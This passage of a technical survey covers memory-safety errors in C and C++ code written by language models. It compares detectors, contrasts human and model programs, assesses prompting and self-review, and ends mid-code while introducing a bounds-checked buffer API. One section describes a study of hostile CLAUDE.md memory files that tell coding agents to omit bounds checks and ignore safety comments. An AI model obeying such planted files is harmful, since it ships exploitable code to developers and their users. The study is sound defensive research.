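The same question applies to the paper's comparison with other tools. The comparison uses an earlier set of 250 programs, from 50 prompts and five models, with 90 findings backed by Z3. Six tools (Semgrep, Bandit, Cppcheck, the Clang Static Analyzer, Flawfinder and CodeQL) together missed 88 of the 90, or 97.8 percent. The two catches were accidental, because a Semgrep rule flagged `strcat` in programs that also contained an overflow.

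A clean report from these analyzers does not mean that anybody has checked the arithmetic in an allocation. The 97.8 percent figure is much weaker evidence, because it is measured against the findings of the detector under test, and on a 64-bit target an analyzer that does not flag `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` may be right. Also, 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, where ordinary integers do not wrap. Blain and Noiseux, who founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the detector, conclude that solver-based checking should be mandatory for security-critical code.

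### Model and human programs for the same tasks

Unlike these studies, *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people, although in C++ rather than C. The researchers took 851 contest problems from a public collection dating from 2021, before AI assistants were common. Three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, each attempted every problem three times. The human comparison set had up to two solutions per problem that the contest site had accepted. After discarding answers without usable code, the researchers had 7,223 model programs and 1,695 human ones.

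Every program went through static analysis and ESBMC. Programs that compiled and whose problems came with public tests also ran under ASan and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan), which detects operations such as signed overflow.

| Detector | Model programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio, model to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% of those that compiled | 2.6% | 2.15 |
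| Cppcheck (static) | 34% to 46%, by model | 45% | 0.68 |
| clang-tidy (static) | 28% to 34%, by model | 59% | none given |
| ESBMC | 56.9% of those it could decide | 60.1% | 0.75 |

The odds of a fault are the number of flagged programs divided by the number of unflagged ones. An odds ratio of 2.15 means that these odds were a little over twice as high for model programs as for human ones, after adjusting for how many tests each program passed and for the similarity between solutions to the same problem. A ratio below 1 means that the odds were higher for human programs. All three ratios in the table are statistically significant.

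The 9.3 and 2.6 percent rates both underestimate what a tester would find. The denominator includes every program that compiled, but 291 of the 851 problems have no public tests, so their solutions could not trigger a sanitizer. Among programs that ran at least one test, the rates were 15.5 and 4.3 percent. The gap between the two rates is not an accident of sampling, since no model's rate varied by more than 1.8 percentage points across the three rounds of generation.

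The odds ratio of 2.15 may understate the gap. Without any adjustment, the odds ratio among tested programs is about 4, and much of the drop comes from adjusting for whether programs pass their tests. That adjustment is debatable because an out-of-bounds access can make a program fail a test, so controlling for failed tests may remove part of the difference the researchers wanted to measure.

However, the comparison favors the humans, because their programs had already passed the contest's judge, while the models' were untested first attempts. Among programs that passed every public test, the sanitizers flagged a smaller share of the model programs (14 of 764, or 1.8 percent) than of the human ones (27 of 748, or 3.6 percent). Only 19 percent of the tested model programs passed those tests, compared with 75 percent of the human ones, and the model programs that passed were presumably solutions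 to the easier problems. The safest reading is that first drafts from these models hit a fault at run time two to four times as often as finished human programs do. It doesn't follow that a model's program is worse than a person's once both pass the same tests.

The kinds of fault differ as well. These are the main ones that the sanitizers found, per 100 programs that compiled:

| Fault | Model | Human |
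|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Heap overflow (CWE-122) | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Use of a null pointer (CWE-476) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Stack overflow (CWE-121) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

More than half of the flagged model-written programs had an integer overflow, which is undefined behavior but does not by itself access the wrong memory. The three rows for bounds errors add up to at most 3.4 model-written programs and 1.4 human-written ones per 100. The raw gap for bounds errors alone is therefore closer to 2.3 times than to the 3.6 times that Mahmud and colleagues report for all faults together.

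The heap overflow rate is ten times as high for models, but only four human-written programs had a heap overflow. The human excess in out-of-bounds reads amounts to twenty programs. The labels are also ambiguous, because the paper classifies every heap overflow reported by ASan as CWE-122, and ASan uses that name for both reads and writes. Out-of-bounds indexing reported by UBSan is classified as CWE-125.

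UBSan can check an index only where it knows the array's size, which suggests an explanation that the researchers did not test. Contest programmers like to declare large fixed-size arrays, while models tend to use `vector`, C++'s growable array type, which stores its elements on the heap. The same off-by-one mistake would then appear as CWE-125 in a human program and as CWE-122 in a model's. If so, the two rows partly reflect a difference in style, and only their sum is a fair comparison.

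These results all come from short contest programs written by three models that people can run on their own hardware. Two of the models date from 2024. Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about the strongest commercial models.

### Why the tools disagree

The sanitizers and ESBMC ranked the two groups differently and flagged mostly different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were on both lists. Mahmud and colleagues measure the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of programs on both lists divided by the number on either. Here it is 120 / 1,817, or 0.07; identical lists would score 1.

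From their counts, we can also calculate how often ESBMC found a fault in programs that the sanitizers had flagged. It reached a verdict on 219 of these programs and found a fault in 120, or 55 percent, compared with 59 percent of all the tested programs on which it reached a verdict. Programs in which a sanitizer had caught a real error were therefore no more likely to fail ESBMC's check than the tested programs overall.

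Part of the reason is that the two tools cover different inputs. A sanitizer detects faults that occur when the program runs on the public tests. ESBMC allows the program's input to take any value, including values that the problem statement rules out. Integer overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs in which ESBMC found a fault, and many of these overflows need inputs that no contest would supply.

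The paper's example is a solution by Gemma to a problem called "Bear and Raspberry". Its essential lines are these:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
/* ... */
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d)
```

ESBMC reported that `n - 1` overflows if `n` is -2,147,483,648, the smallest `int`. Mahmud and colleagues present this as a fault that only model checking caught. In a real run, however, the overflow can't happen. The third line would request a `vector` with a negative number of elements, which C++ converts to an enormous unsigned number, and the request would fail with an exception before the loop starts. This example shows that a solver's counterexample holds only for the solver's version of the program, though it doesn't show how many of the other findings have the same problem.

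The tools also differ in how far they follow a program. In this study ESBMC followed each loop for ten iterations and did not report which loops it had left unfinished. Another Gemma program counts its steps in an `int`, which overflows after more than two billion iterations. UBSan detected this on three of eight tests, while ESBMC reported success. The limit can also hide overflows of small buffers. If the name reader copied one byte per iteration, its first write outside the 16-byte buffer would come in iteration 17, and a check that stopped after ten would miss it.

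ESBMC often reached no verdict. It timed out on 3,036 of the 8,918 programs and could not read 2,315 others. It had reached no verdict on 438 of the 537 tested programs that only the sanitizers flagged. Before the researchers edited the sources, ESBMC failed to read 90 percent of the human programs, mostly because they included `bits/stdc++.h`, a header popular with contest programmers that ESBMC cannot parse. After the edits, it decided 59 percent of the human programs and between 33 and 39 percent of each model's. The 60.1 and 56.9 percent in the table therefore describe different portions of the two groups, and the odds ratio of 0.75 deserves much less weight than the 2.15.

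Static analysis gave a different result from both for a simpler reason. Most of Cppcheck's warnings in this study concerned code quality, and longer programs received more of them. After the researchers adjusted for length, model programs were less likely than human ones to receive a warning. Screening this code with Cppcheck alone would not have shown that the model programs failed more often when run.

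The sanitizer figures are the most reliable minimum for bounds errors, because each error they count occurred on an input the program was supposed to handle. They miss errors that the tests did not trigger, and tests for contest problems include almost no hostile input.

### Static analysis of prompted and committed code

Static analyzers also give different results from one another. Shahid and colleagues wrote 84 prompts based on MITRE's weaknesses for C and C++ and gave them to ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several small open-weight models. They then ran three analyzers on the answers. With an ordinary prompt, CodeQL flagged between 10 and 34 percent of each model's files, while CodeShield, Meta's tool for model-written code, flagged between 0 and 8 percent.

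CodeQL can analyze C and C++ only if the code compiles, but the percentages are shares of all the files a model wrote, so a file that did not compile counted as clean. The figures for the third tool, Snyk Code, look like a copying error. Its row for the share of vulnerable files is identical to CodeQL's, including 34 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the paper says Snyk found nothing in that model's code.

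Snyk and CodeShield had no type of weakness in common, so none appeared in the results of all three tools. This is partly because the tools can give similar errors different CWE numbers. Snyk's most frequent finding was CWE-122, a heap overflow, and CodeShield's was CWE-119, the broader category that includes it. One tool can also give a single finding several numbers. CodeQL's counts for CWE-120, CWE-787 and CWE-805, which all concern writing too much into a buffer, never differ by more than one for any model. Adding these counts together would count the same overrun three times.

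The rates so far come from code that researchers asked for, but Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, studied code that developers had asked for and kept. They searched 321,000 commits (recorded changes) in public C and C++ projects for signs of AI authorship, such as the co-author line that some assistants add. From the matching commits they extracted 21,430 functions, 59 percent of them in C++ and two thirds from Anthropic's Claude Code. They ran three static analysis tools on each function and called it vulnerable if at least two raised a warning. By that measure, 1,540 functions (7.2 percent) were vulnerable. Another 12.5 percent had a warning from only one tool. Copying without a size check and out-of-bounds writes made up 63 percent of the vulnerable group.

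This is far below the rates near 60 percent, but it counts functions, which are smaller units than programs, and developers had presumably reviewed or tested some of this code before they committed it. The method can also overcount or undercount unsafe functions. Flawfinder and the third tool, a set of 54 text patterns, both look for the names of risky functions, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence. The tools checked one function at a time, so they could not account for a check in the caller. They would probably miss a loop that runs one step too far, because that error involves no risky function.

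Farhad and Dass checked 100 of the flagged functions by hand and reached similar judgments, with an agreement score of 0.79 out of 1. The score does not measure how many of the 100 were truly vulnerable. The sample is also lopsided, since 29 percent of the functions come from a single project, Serial-Studio.

There is no human baseline here either, so the 7.2 percent figure is not enough to tell whether assistants make these projects more or less safe. Running the same three tools over functions that people wrote in the same projects would provide that baseline.

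### Newer models

Jarrin and colleagues tested four open-weight models that they describe as the frontier of 2026. The C programs these models wrote mostly compiled, but then often leaked memory or hung. A leak, which is memory that a program never releases, can exhaust the machine's memory but is not a bounds error. The researchers also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each fragment of text, made fewer static-analysis errors relative to code length than conventional models. The study included only two models of each kind, which is weak evidence for a general rule. The two mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2, are also the two largest, so size could explain the difference equally well.

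*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models with published results. It follows seven families of models over three generations each, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash. Every model wrote 100 answers to each of 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The tasks come from the CWEval benchmark, which gives the model a function's first line and a comment describing what the function should do, with no mention of security. CWEval checks that each function works and also runs it on an input designed to trigger one specific weakness.

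The design avoids several of the problems above, because an answer counts as insecure only if it misbehaves when it runs, and a harmless function that doesn't work gets no credit. The main measure is the share of answers that work but fail the security test. Across all five languages, this share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro among the newest flagship models. In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more working, secure code than the oldest.

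Santos de Moura and colleagues calculated the share of working answers in each language that were insecure, and C had the highest in 27 of 32 models. C had also improved the least in four of the seven model families. But this result has little to do with memory. C's resistance to improvement came mostly from two weaknesses, file paths that lead outside their intended folder and web text that isn't escaped. Escaping takes a single call in Python or Go, while a C programmer has to write the function. In every model, the separate group of C tasks for memory safety had the lowest rate of insecure answers of any group.

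That is the most encouraging evidence about bounds errors in recent models, but it has limits. Each task is one function, and its security test checks for one weakness. In the web tasks, for instance, the researchers counted C answers that built a page with `strcat(message, username)` as insecure because the text was not escaped. The same call can also overrun `message`, but a test for escaping isn't designed to trigger that. CWEval has been public since before most of these models appeared, so some models' training data may include its tasks.

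The trend has not been steady either. The newest OpenAI models did worse on out-of-bounds reads than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had made no such errors in working code. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any model in the newest generation. The benchmark tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks, so a single awkward task could produce either result. Santos de Moura and colleagues treat these results as observations about those tasks.

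None of these studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so they provide no rate for C written by the current frontier models.

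## Instructing a model to write safer C

The easiest way to get safer C from a language model is to ask for it. An instruction takes a few words, can be used with any model and requires no other changes to the project. Its effect depends mostly on how much it leaves to the model's judgment.

The simplest way to instruct a model to write safer C is to add a sentence to the prompt. Developers can avoid repeating that sentence by putting it in an instruction file in the project's repository. Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. Developers can also include examples of other tasks with good solutions in the prompt, or ask the model to review and correct its answer.

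### What the OpenSSF guide recommends for C

In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a guide to instructing AI code assistants to write safer code, with contributors from Microsoft, Google and Red Hat. Its two sentences of advice on C and C++ say that the assistant should use bounds-checked functions, such as `strncpy` or `strlcpy` in place of `strcpy`, avoid `gets`, and include constants for buffer sizes. The assistant should also turn on compiler defenses in any build configuration it suggests.

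The guide lists three of these defenses. A stack canary is a value that the compiler places near a function's return address and checks before the function returns, stopping the program if an overrun has changed it. "Fortify source" replaces calls such as `memcpy` with versions that compare the length with the buffer's size, where the compiler can determine that size. DEP, also called NX, stops the processor from running data as instructions. All three limit what an overrun can do once the model has written the faulty code. Fortify source can't help inside the name reader if the compiler analyzes that function on its own, because `out` is a raw pointer to a buffer of unknown size.

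The advice on copying needs a closer look, because one of the two functions it recommends has a well-known trap.

```c
char name[16];
strncpy(name, "Maximilian Weber", sizeof name);  /* 16 characters */
size_t k = strlen(name);                         /* reads past name[15] */
```

`strncpy` writes exactly as many bytes as its third argument specifies. If the source is shorter, it fills the rest with zeros. If the source is as long or longer, it writes no terminating zero. "Maximilian Weber" has 16 characters, so no byte of `name` is zero, and `strlen` keeps counting into the memory after it. The copy stays in bounds, but the out-of-bounds read happens on a later line, possibly in another file. Because it is a read, the program may well keep running and send the neighboring bytes to somebody.

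`strlcpy` is the better half of the recommendation. It always leaves room for the zero (unless the size is 0) and returns the full length of the source, so the program can reject a name that did not fit:

```c
if (strlcpy(name, src, sizeof name) >= sizeof name) return -1;
```

The GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, added `strlcpy` only in 2023, so the `snprintf` check from earlier is more portable.

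Neither function suits the name reader, because the name in the packet has no terminating zero. `strlcpy` reads its source until it reaches a zero, which takes it past the end of the packet. Given the packet 3, A, n, a, `strncpy` with a limit of 16 copies the three letters and may read 13 more bytes. With a limit of `n`, it writes `n` bytes just as `memcpy` did. A model that followed the guide exactly could therefore replace a `memcpy` that needs two checks with a "safe" function that needs the same two.

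OpenSSF also expects that such instructions may lead the assistant to mark risky operations with comments like `// ensure no buffer overflow`. A hurried reviewer may take such a comment as evidence that the bounds were checked, even if they weren't.

Some of the OpenSSF guide's other advice is sounder. It suggests keeping instructions short and copying only the relevant parts of its long sample text, because rules about irrelevant attacks can lead the model to write unnecessary or wrong code. It also advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, since in some experiments that either failed to improve the code or made it worse.

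### Fixing the interface, the operations and the build

The instruction "use safe functions" leaves the model to decide which functions are safe and how large each buffer is. In the name reader, nothing inside the function gives the buffer's size. *SCGAgent* (2025) describes a system whose guidelines avoid the need for this kind of judgment by naming the function to avoid and the one to use, for example `strtol` instead of `atoi` for turning text into a number. (`atoi` has undefined behavior when the number doesn't fit in an `int`, and it doesn't report errors.) Following such a rule is easier for the model than deciding whether a piece of code is safe in a large program.

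Banning functions goes only so far, however. Lee and colleagues' warnings to GPT-5 worked much less well for `memcpy` than for `gets`. No replacement for `memcpy` would know the right length. An instruction has to supply the length, and for the name reader it could look like this:

```text
Write this C17 function in name.c. Do not change its signature.

  int read_name(char *out, size_t cap,
                const unsigned char *packet, size_t len);

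out has room for cap bytes. packet holds len bytes.
packet[0] is the name's length n. The name follows, with no zero after it.

A prompt can specify that the function returns -1 and writes nothing if len is 0, if n > len - 1, or if n >= cap, and that it tests these conditions in that order before copying. Otherwise, the function should copy the name, add a terminating zero and return 0.

Copy with a single memcpy. Do not call strcpy, strncpy, strlcpy or strlen.

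Build with: -std=c17 -Wall -Wextra -Werror -g -fsanitize=address,undefined
Run it with len = 0, n = len, n = cap - 1 and n = cap.
```

A correct answer is short:

```c
int read_name(char *out, size_t cap,
              const unsigned char *packet, size_t len)
{
    if (len == 0) return -1;
    size_t n = packet[0];
    if (n > len - 1 || n >= cap) return -1;
    memcpy(out, packet + 1, n);
    out[n] = '\0';
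    return 0;
}
```

The check `n > len - 1` now rejects the 4-byte packet that begins with 200, since 200 is greater than 3. The 17-byte packet with a 16-character name passes that check, but `n >= cap` rejects it. The last two lines of the instruction differ from the rest because an agent can run the build command and the test, and either one can fail, whereas nothing happens if the model ignores a request to be careful.

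The function still relies on the caller to pass the correct `cap` and `len`. A type that stores a pointer with its length removes most of that risk.

This prompt is long for a ten-line function, and a developer who has to spell out every check might as well write the code. It is more useful when the same few rules apply to many functions, as in a message parser. Facts specific to one function (which parameter gives which capacity) go in that function's prompt, and the rest can stay in a standing file.

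### What a general reminder achieves

Blain and Noiseux found that a general security instruction barely lowered the share of flagged programs, which is the best evidence against relying on a reminder. The table shows this result for each model, along with a separate test in which each model reviewed its own faulty programs.

| Model | Flagged, ordinary prompt | Flagged, security prompt | Own faulty programs recognized |
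|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 33 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 33 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 13 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 14 of 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 14 of 17 |

In total, the number of flagged programs fell from 162 to 152, and Blain and Noiseux call a change of that size noise. Authentication and cryptography improved a little, while allocation faults did not. The allocation result shows that the models mostly left out the overflow guard that the prompt explicitly requested, but given the detector's 32-bit assumption, it doesn't show that the programs stayed dangerous.

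These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones respond much better. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities in real software, in seven languages including C. An agent has to write a missing function, a missing file or a large part of a project from a specification that never mentions security. Hidden tests then run the code, with one set checking that it works and another attacking it. The researchers reran four agents with one sentence added to each task, asking for code that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The table gives the functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks whose code passed both sets of tests.

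| Model | No reminder | One-sentence reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of working code hardly changed, so the first three models did not make their code more secure by breaking it. On memory safety tasks, those three reached about 50 percent, compared with 29 to 42 percent for the six models that Wu and colleagues tested without a reminder.

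That is a large improvement from one sentence, and it means the pessimistic conclusion about instructions in *Broken by Default* no longer holds in general. The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results disagree. Wu's agents could build and run the project and used their highest reasoning settings. Wu's tests also attacked the finished program, while Blain and Noiseux's detector only examined the source code. Still, even with the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that worked but failed the security tests on about 41 percent of all tasks.

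### Specific guidance does more

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) varied how specific the instruction was. It tested three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running Qwen3.6. The tasks were in Python and seldom involved buffers, so only the pattern of results carries over to C, and perhaps only in part. The table shows how often the agents wrote code that worked but was vulnerable.

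| Guidance added to the prompt | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 secure-coding principles from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles, chosen by hand | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for this class of code | 16.7% |
| What the code for this particular task must check | 6.9% |
| A description of the benchmark's own fix | 8.1% |

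Only the last three rows differ reliably from no guidance. The general principles failed even though one of them directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 tasks. The agents had the right rule but did not apply it to their code.

Guo and colleagues point out that somebody who already knows the vulnerability has to write the guidance behind the 6.9 percent figure, which makes it impractical across many tasks. This is probably less of a problem for bounds errors, because a developer doesn't need to foresee a particular bug to know that a function with a pointer parameter needs that buffer's capacity, and that the input's claimed length may be false. No study cited here has compared prompts that state capacities with prompts that omit them.

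Telling a model which weakness to avoid is not enough either. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for secure production code and described the weakness to avoid. A static analyzer still flagged 23 percent of the answers, partly because the researchers had selected prompts that tend to produce flagged code. They then had a program repeatedly rewrite the standing instructions, using the analyzer's findings as the score, which cut the flagged share by up to 48 percent. This study also used Python rather than C. Because the same analyzer provided both the score and the final measurement, some of the gain may come from code that avoids the analyzer's patterns without being safer.

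The evidence from C itself is more limited and less encouraging. OpenSSF quotes a 2025 study by Dilgren and colleagues in which models filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Telling the models to act as security experts gave no consistent improvement. Including a security policy in the prompt raised the rate of working, secure code by 1.6 percentage points on average, and larger models gained more. The models are now old, but the tasks resemble real work far more than writing a single function does.

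### Worked examples

In their comparison of human-written and model-written C++, Mahmud and colleagues tested whether adding examples to the prompt reduced sanitizer errors. They picked 100 of their contest problems at random and began every prompt with the same two human solutions to other problems, both of which had passed all their tests without a sanitizer error. Among programs that ran at least one test, 16.8 percent had a sanitizer error without the examples (79 of 470) and 12.9 percent had one with them (20 of 155).

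The odds ratio was 0.75, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.17, so the examples may have halved the odds of an error or raised them slightly. There were only 20 errors in the group that had examples, so the test could have detected only a reduction of about one half. The result is therefore "no detectable change", which is not evidence that examples don't work.

The examples were also of little help because they were clean programs for unrelated tasks and did not show which lines kept them in bounds. SecCoder, an earlier system that Mahmud and colleagues describe, instead searched a collection of secure code for the program most similar to the task. It improved security for small open models, but less in C++ than in Python. For a message parser, the natural example would be an existing parser from the same project that already checks its lengths.

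### Instruction files in the repository

Rules about C can go in a standing file such as CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic describes that file as context for the model, with no guarantee that the agent will obey it.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 real tasks. Context files, which give an agent knowledge about the project, had no measurable effect on whether the code was correct. Any effect was smaller than 10 to 15 points. The agents failed at designing and connecting the code, which context files don't fix. Khatri did not measure security.

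*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) measured the effect of hostile memory files on C and C++ code. An attacker who can edit CLAUDE.md, for instance through a proposed change to the project, can influence the agent without changing the developer's prompt. The researchers wrote two files for each of 12 kinds of weakness. One presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering, on the grounds that callers have already validated the data. The other demanded that the agent leave the checks out and told it to ignore code comments that suggest a bounds check.

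The experiment used 36 tasks, each of which required an agent to fill in missing code in a real project. Every task came from a flaw found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, which supplied an input that crashed the faulty code. Code counted as secure if it compiled and that input no longer triggered a sanitizer error. Each agent did every task once without a file and once with each version of the file.

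| Agent and model | Tasks compared | Named the file in its final message | Called the file an attack in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | in about two thirds of sessions | never (only summaries recorded) |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 27B | 30 | rarely | sometimes |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 | rarely | a third of sessions with the forceful file, none with the milder one |

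The hostile files changed the share of secure code by between -8 and +6 percentage points, at most three tasks for any agent. The researchers treat any shift of fewer than six tasks as indistinguishable from chance. Four of the six changes were improvements. In 30 of the 204 comparisons, only one of the two versions was secure, and in half of those it was the version written with the file.

The study included no helpful file, such as one asking for bounds checks, so it can't show whether such a file would do equally little. With one run per task, it could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The results varied considerably by themselves. About one pair in seven came out differently, so a developer who adds a rule, runs the agent once and gets safe code has learned almost nothing about the rule's effect.

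An agent's account of its work also doesn't establish whether the code is safe. On one task, Claude Code reported that it had "added no extra null or bounds checks" because CLAUDE.md asked for none, and warned that bad input could still make the program use a null pointer. The report was honest and useful, but the code was vulnerable. On another task, DeepSeek concluded in its reasoning that the file was an attempt to make it write unsafe code and decided to ignore it. Its code was still vulnerable, although the version written without the file was secure.

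Agents also don't record useful lessons unprompted. Guo and colleagues' agents fixed 85.7 percent of their vulnerabilities after seeing the failed tests, yet none wrote down the lesson. In new sessions they made the same kind of mistake 26.7 percent of the time, about as often as agents that had never seen it. When the researchers asked for notes, 13 of the 28 were tied to specific functions or fields in the task just fixed. Anyone who lets an agent write its own C rules should check that they apply beyond the task that produced them.

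### Asking the model to review its code

OpenSSF's guide suggests replying to a model's answer with "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then asking for an improved version. This worked well with older models. The guide cites an experiment in which two such rounds greatly reduced the density of weaknesses.

Blain and Noiseux's models recognized 70 of 89 faulty programs, but the test contained no safe programs, so it could not show how often the models would wrongly flag safe code. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested models on both kinds in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*. They gave 14 models C programs from a competition for verification tools and asked whether each program obeyed a stated rule. For memory safety, 50 programs obeyed the rule and 50 broke it.

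| Model | Safe programs judged safe | Unsafe programs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% | 39.0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 98.5% | 33.5% |

Models err mostly by approving unsafe code, and approval from some of them is very weak evidence that the code is safe. They miss more violations in longer programs. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 72.5 percent of the memory-safety violations, and Qwen3-32B caught 5 percent. The researchers ran these tests without the models' extended reasoning modes, so the results may understate what the models would find with more time.

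Bayer and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the wrong answers by cause. In 68 percent of the missed memory-safety violations, the model under test had not considered the input or path that triggers the error. In another 28 percent it had found the error and then explained it away. One program declares a structure of eight 4-byte integers and one 8-byte number, 40 bytes in all, and clears it with this call:

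```c
memset((void *)(&cstats), 0, 41UL);
```

Devstral 2 123B correctly calculated that the structure has 40 bytes and that the call writes 41. It then reasoned that the extra byte was still on the stack and would not crash the program, and concluded, "This is acceptable." The prompt included a definition of memory safety and an instruction to judge only that, but the model instead judged the code by whether it would crash. Programmers often apply the same standard when they discuss C.

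More specific reviews seem to correlate with safer code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), 64 percent of samples were secure when the model's critique named particular lines, functions or weaknesses, compared with 56 percent when it gave general advice like "use secure functions". The difference is modest, and easier tasks may have produced both sharper critiques and safer code. A request such as "for each `memcpy`, state the size of both buffers and the line that guarantees it" at least gives a person something to check.

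Repeatedly asking a model to make its code safer has diminishing returns. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), which covers ten rounds of improvement with older models, only 27 percent of the rounds with security-focused prompts left the code safer overall. Most of these were among the first three rounds, and later rounds tended to add subtler flaws. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), GPT-4o's code still became less secure 28.6 percent of the time when prompts explicitly asked for hardening. A model that rewrites working code can delete a check as easily as add one, and *SecReason* (2026) notes that self-review has no outside feedback to catch a deleted check.

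### Why an instruction cannot serve as the check

Instructions help most when they give the model information it could not have worked out, such as a buffer's capacity, or when they replace a judgment call with a rule. With recent models, even a vague one-sentence reminder is worth including. Instructions change how often a model makes mistakes, but the error rate never reached zero in any of these experiments.

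If the best figure above, 6.9 percent, held for C, about seven of 100 functions would work but still be vulnerable. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 were safe would be less than one in a thousand. The instruction would not show which seven were vulnerable, and the model might approve several of them when reviewing its own code.

OpenSSF's sample text tells the assistant to "run or simulate" tools such as CodeQL and to revise the code until it passes all the simulated scans. A simulated scan is the model's guess at what a scanner would report, so it is prone to miss the same bugs the model missed when writing the code. Only the instruction to run the tools is useful, because a real tool can show that the model is wrong. Giving the tool's output back to the model is a separate method with its own results.

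## Passing buffers together with their length

The four-parameter name reader still depends on its caller to pass correct lengths. `cap` and `len` have the same type, so a caller that swaps them gets no warning.

A C program can instead keep each pointer and its length in one structure and make every access through a few functions that check it against that length. The model then calls those functions rather than writing the checks itself.

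### Two types and their operations

A span is a read-only view of memory owned by another part of the program. A writable buffer needs a capacity as well as a length, because the space available can differ from the space already used.

```c
#define MUST_USE __attribute__((warn_unused_result))

typedef struct { const uint8_t *ptr_; size_t len_; } span;
typedef struct { uint8_t *ptr_; size_t len_, cap_; } buf;
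```

`uint8_t` is an unsigned byte. The trailing underscores mark fields that only one file, `buffer.c`, may touch. That file holds the core operations:

```c
MUST_USE bool span_get(span s, size_t i, uint8_t *out)
{
    if (i >= s.len_) return false;
    *out = s.ptr_[i];
    return true;
}

MUST_USE bool span_sub(span s, size_t off, size_t n, span *out)
{
    if (off > s.len_ || n > s.len_ - off) return false;
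    *out = (span){ s.ptr_ + off, n };
    return true;
}

MUST_USE bool span_read_u16(span *s, uint16_t *out)
{
    if (s->len_ < 2) return false;
    *out = (uint16_t)((s->ptr_[0] << 8) | s->ptr_[1]);
    s->ptr_ += 2;
    s->len_ -= 2;
    return true;
}

MUST_USE bool buf_append(buf *b, span s)
{
    if (s.len_ > b->cap_ - b->len_) return false;
    memmove(b->ptr_ + b->len_, s.ptr_, s.len_);
    b->len_ += s.len_;
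    return true;
}
```

`span_sub` returns a smaller view of the same memory without copying it. Like the corrected file-format check earlier, it subtracts only after checking that the result can't wrap. It also rejects the negative length from an earlier example, because C converts that length to a value far larger than any span.

`span_read_u16` reads a two-byte number, most significant byte first, which is the usual order in network formats. It then moves the start of the span past those two bytes, so a parser can read successive fields without keeping its own offset.

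`buf_append` is safe only while `len_` is no greater than `cap_`. If other code set `len_` to 20 in a 16-byte buffer, `cap_ - len_` would wrap to a huge number and every later append would pass the bounds check. Preventing such assignments is the main reason to keep the fields private.

`MUST_USE` makes GCC and Clang warn when a caller ignores the result. Whoever writes `buffer.c` should also make sure that even an empty span holds a valid address, because adding zero to a null pointer is undefined behavior in C17.

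### The name reader with spans

The rest of the program treats the name as a string, so the module also needs an operation that copies a span and adds the terminating zero.

```c
MUST_USE bool buf_set_string(buf *b, span s)
{
    if (s.len_ >= b->cap_) return false;
    memmove(b->ptr_, s.ptr_, s.len_);
    b->ptr_[s.len_] = '\0';
    b->len_ = s.len_;
    return true;
}
```

Two separate appends, one for the name and one for the zero, would be worse. A 16-character name would fill the buffer, the second append would fail, and the buffer would hold text without an end. With the combined operation, the name reader becomes:

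```c
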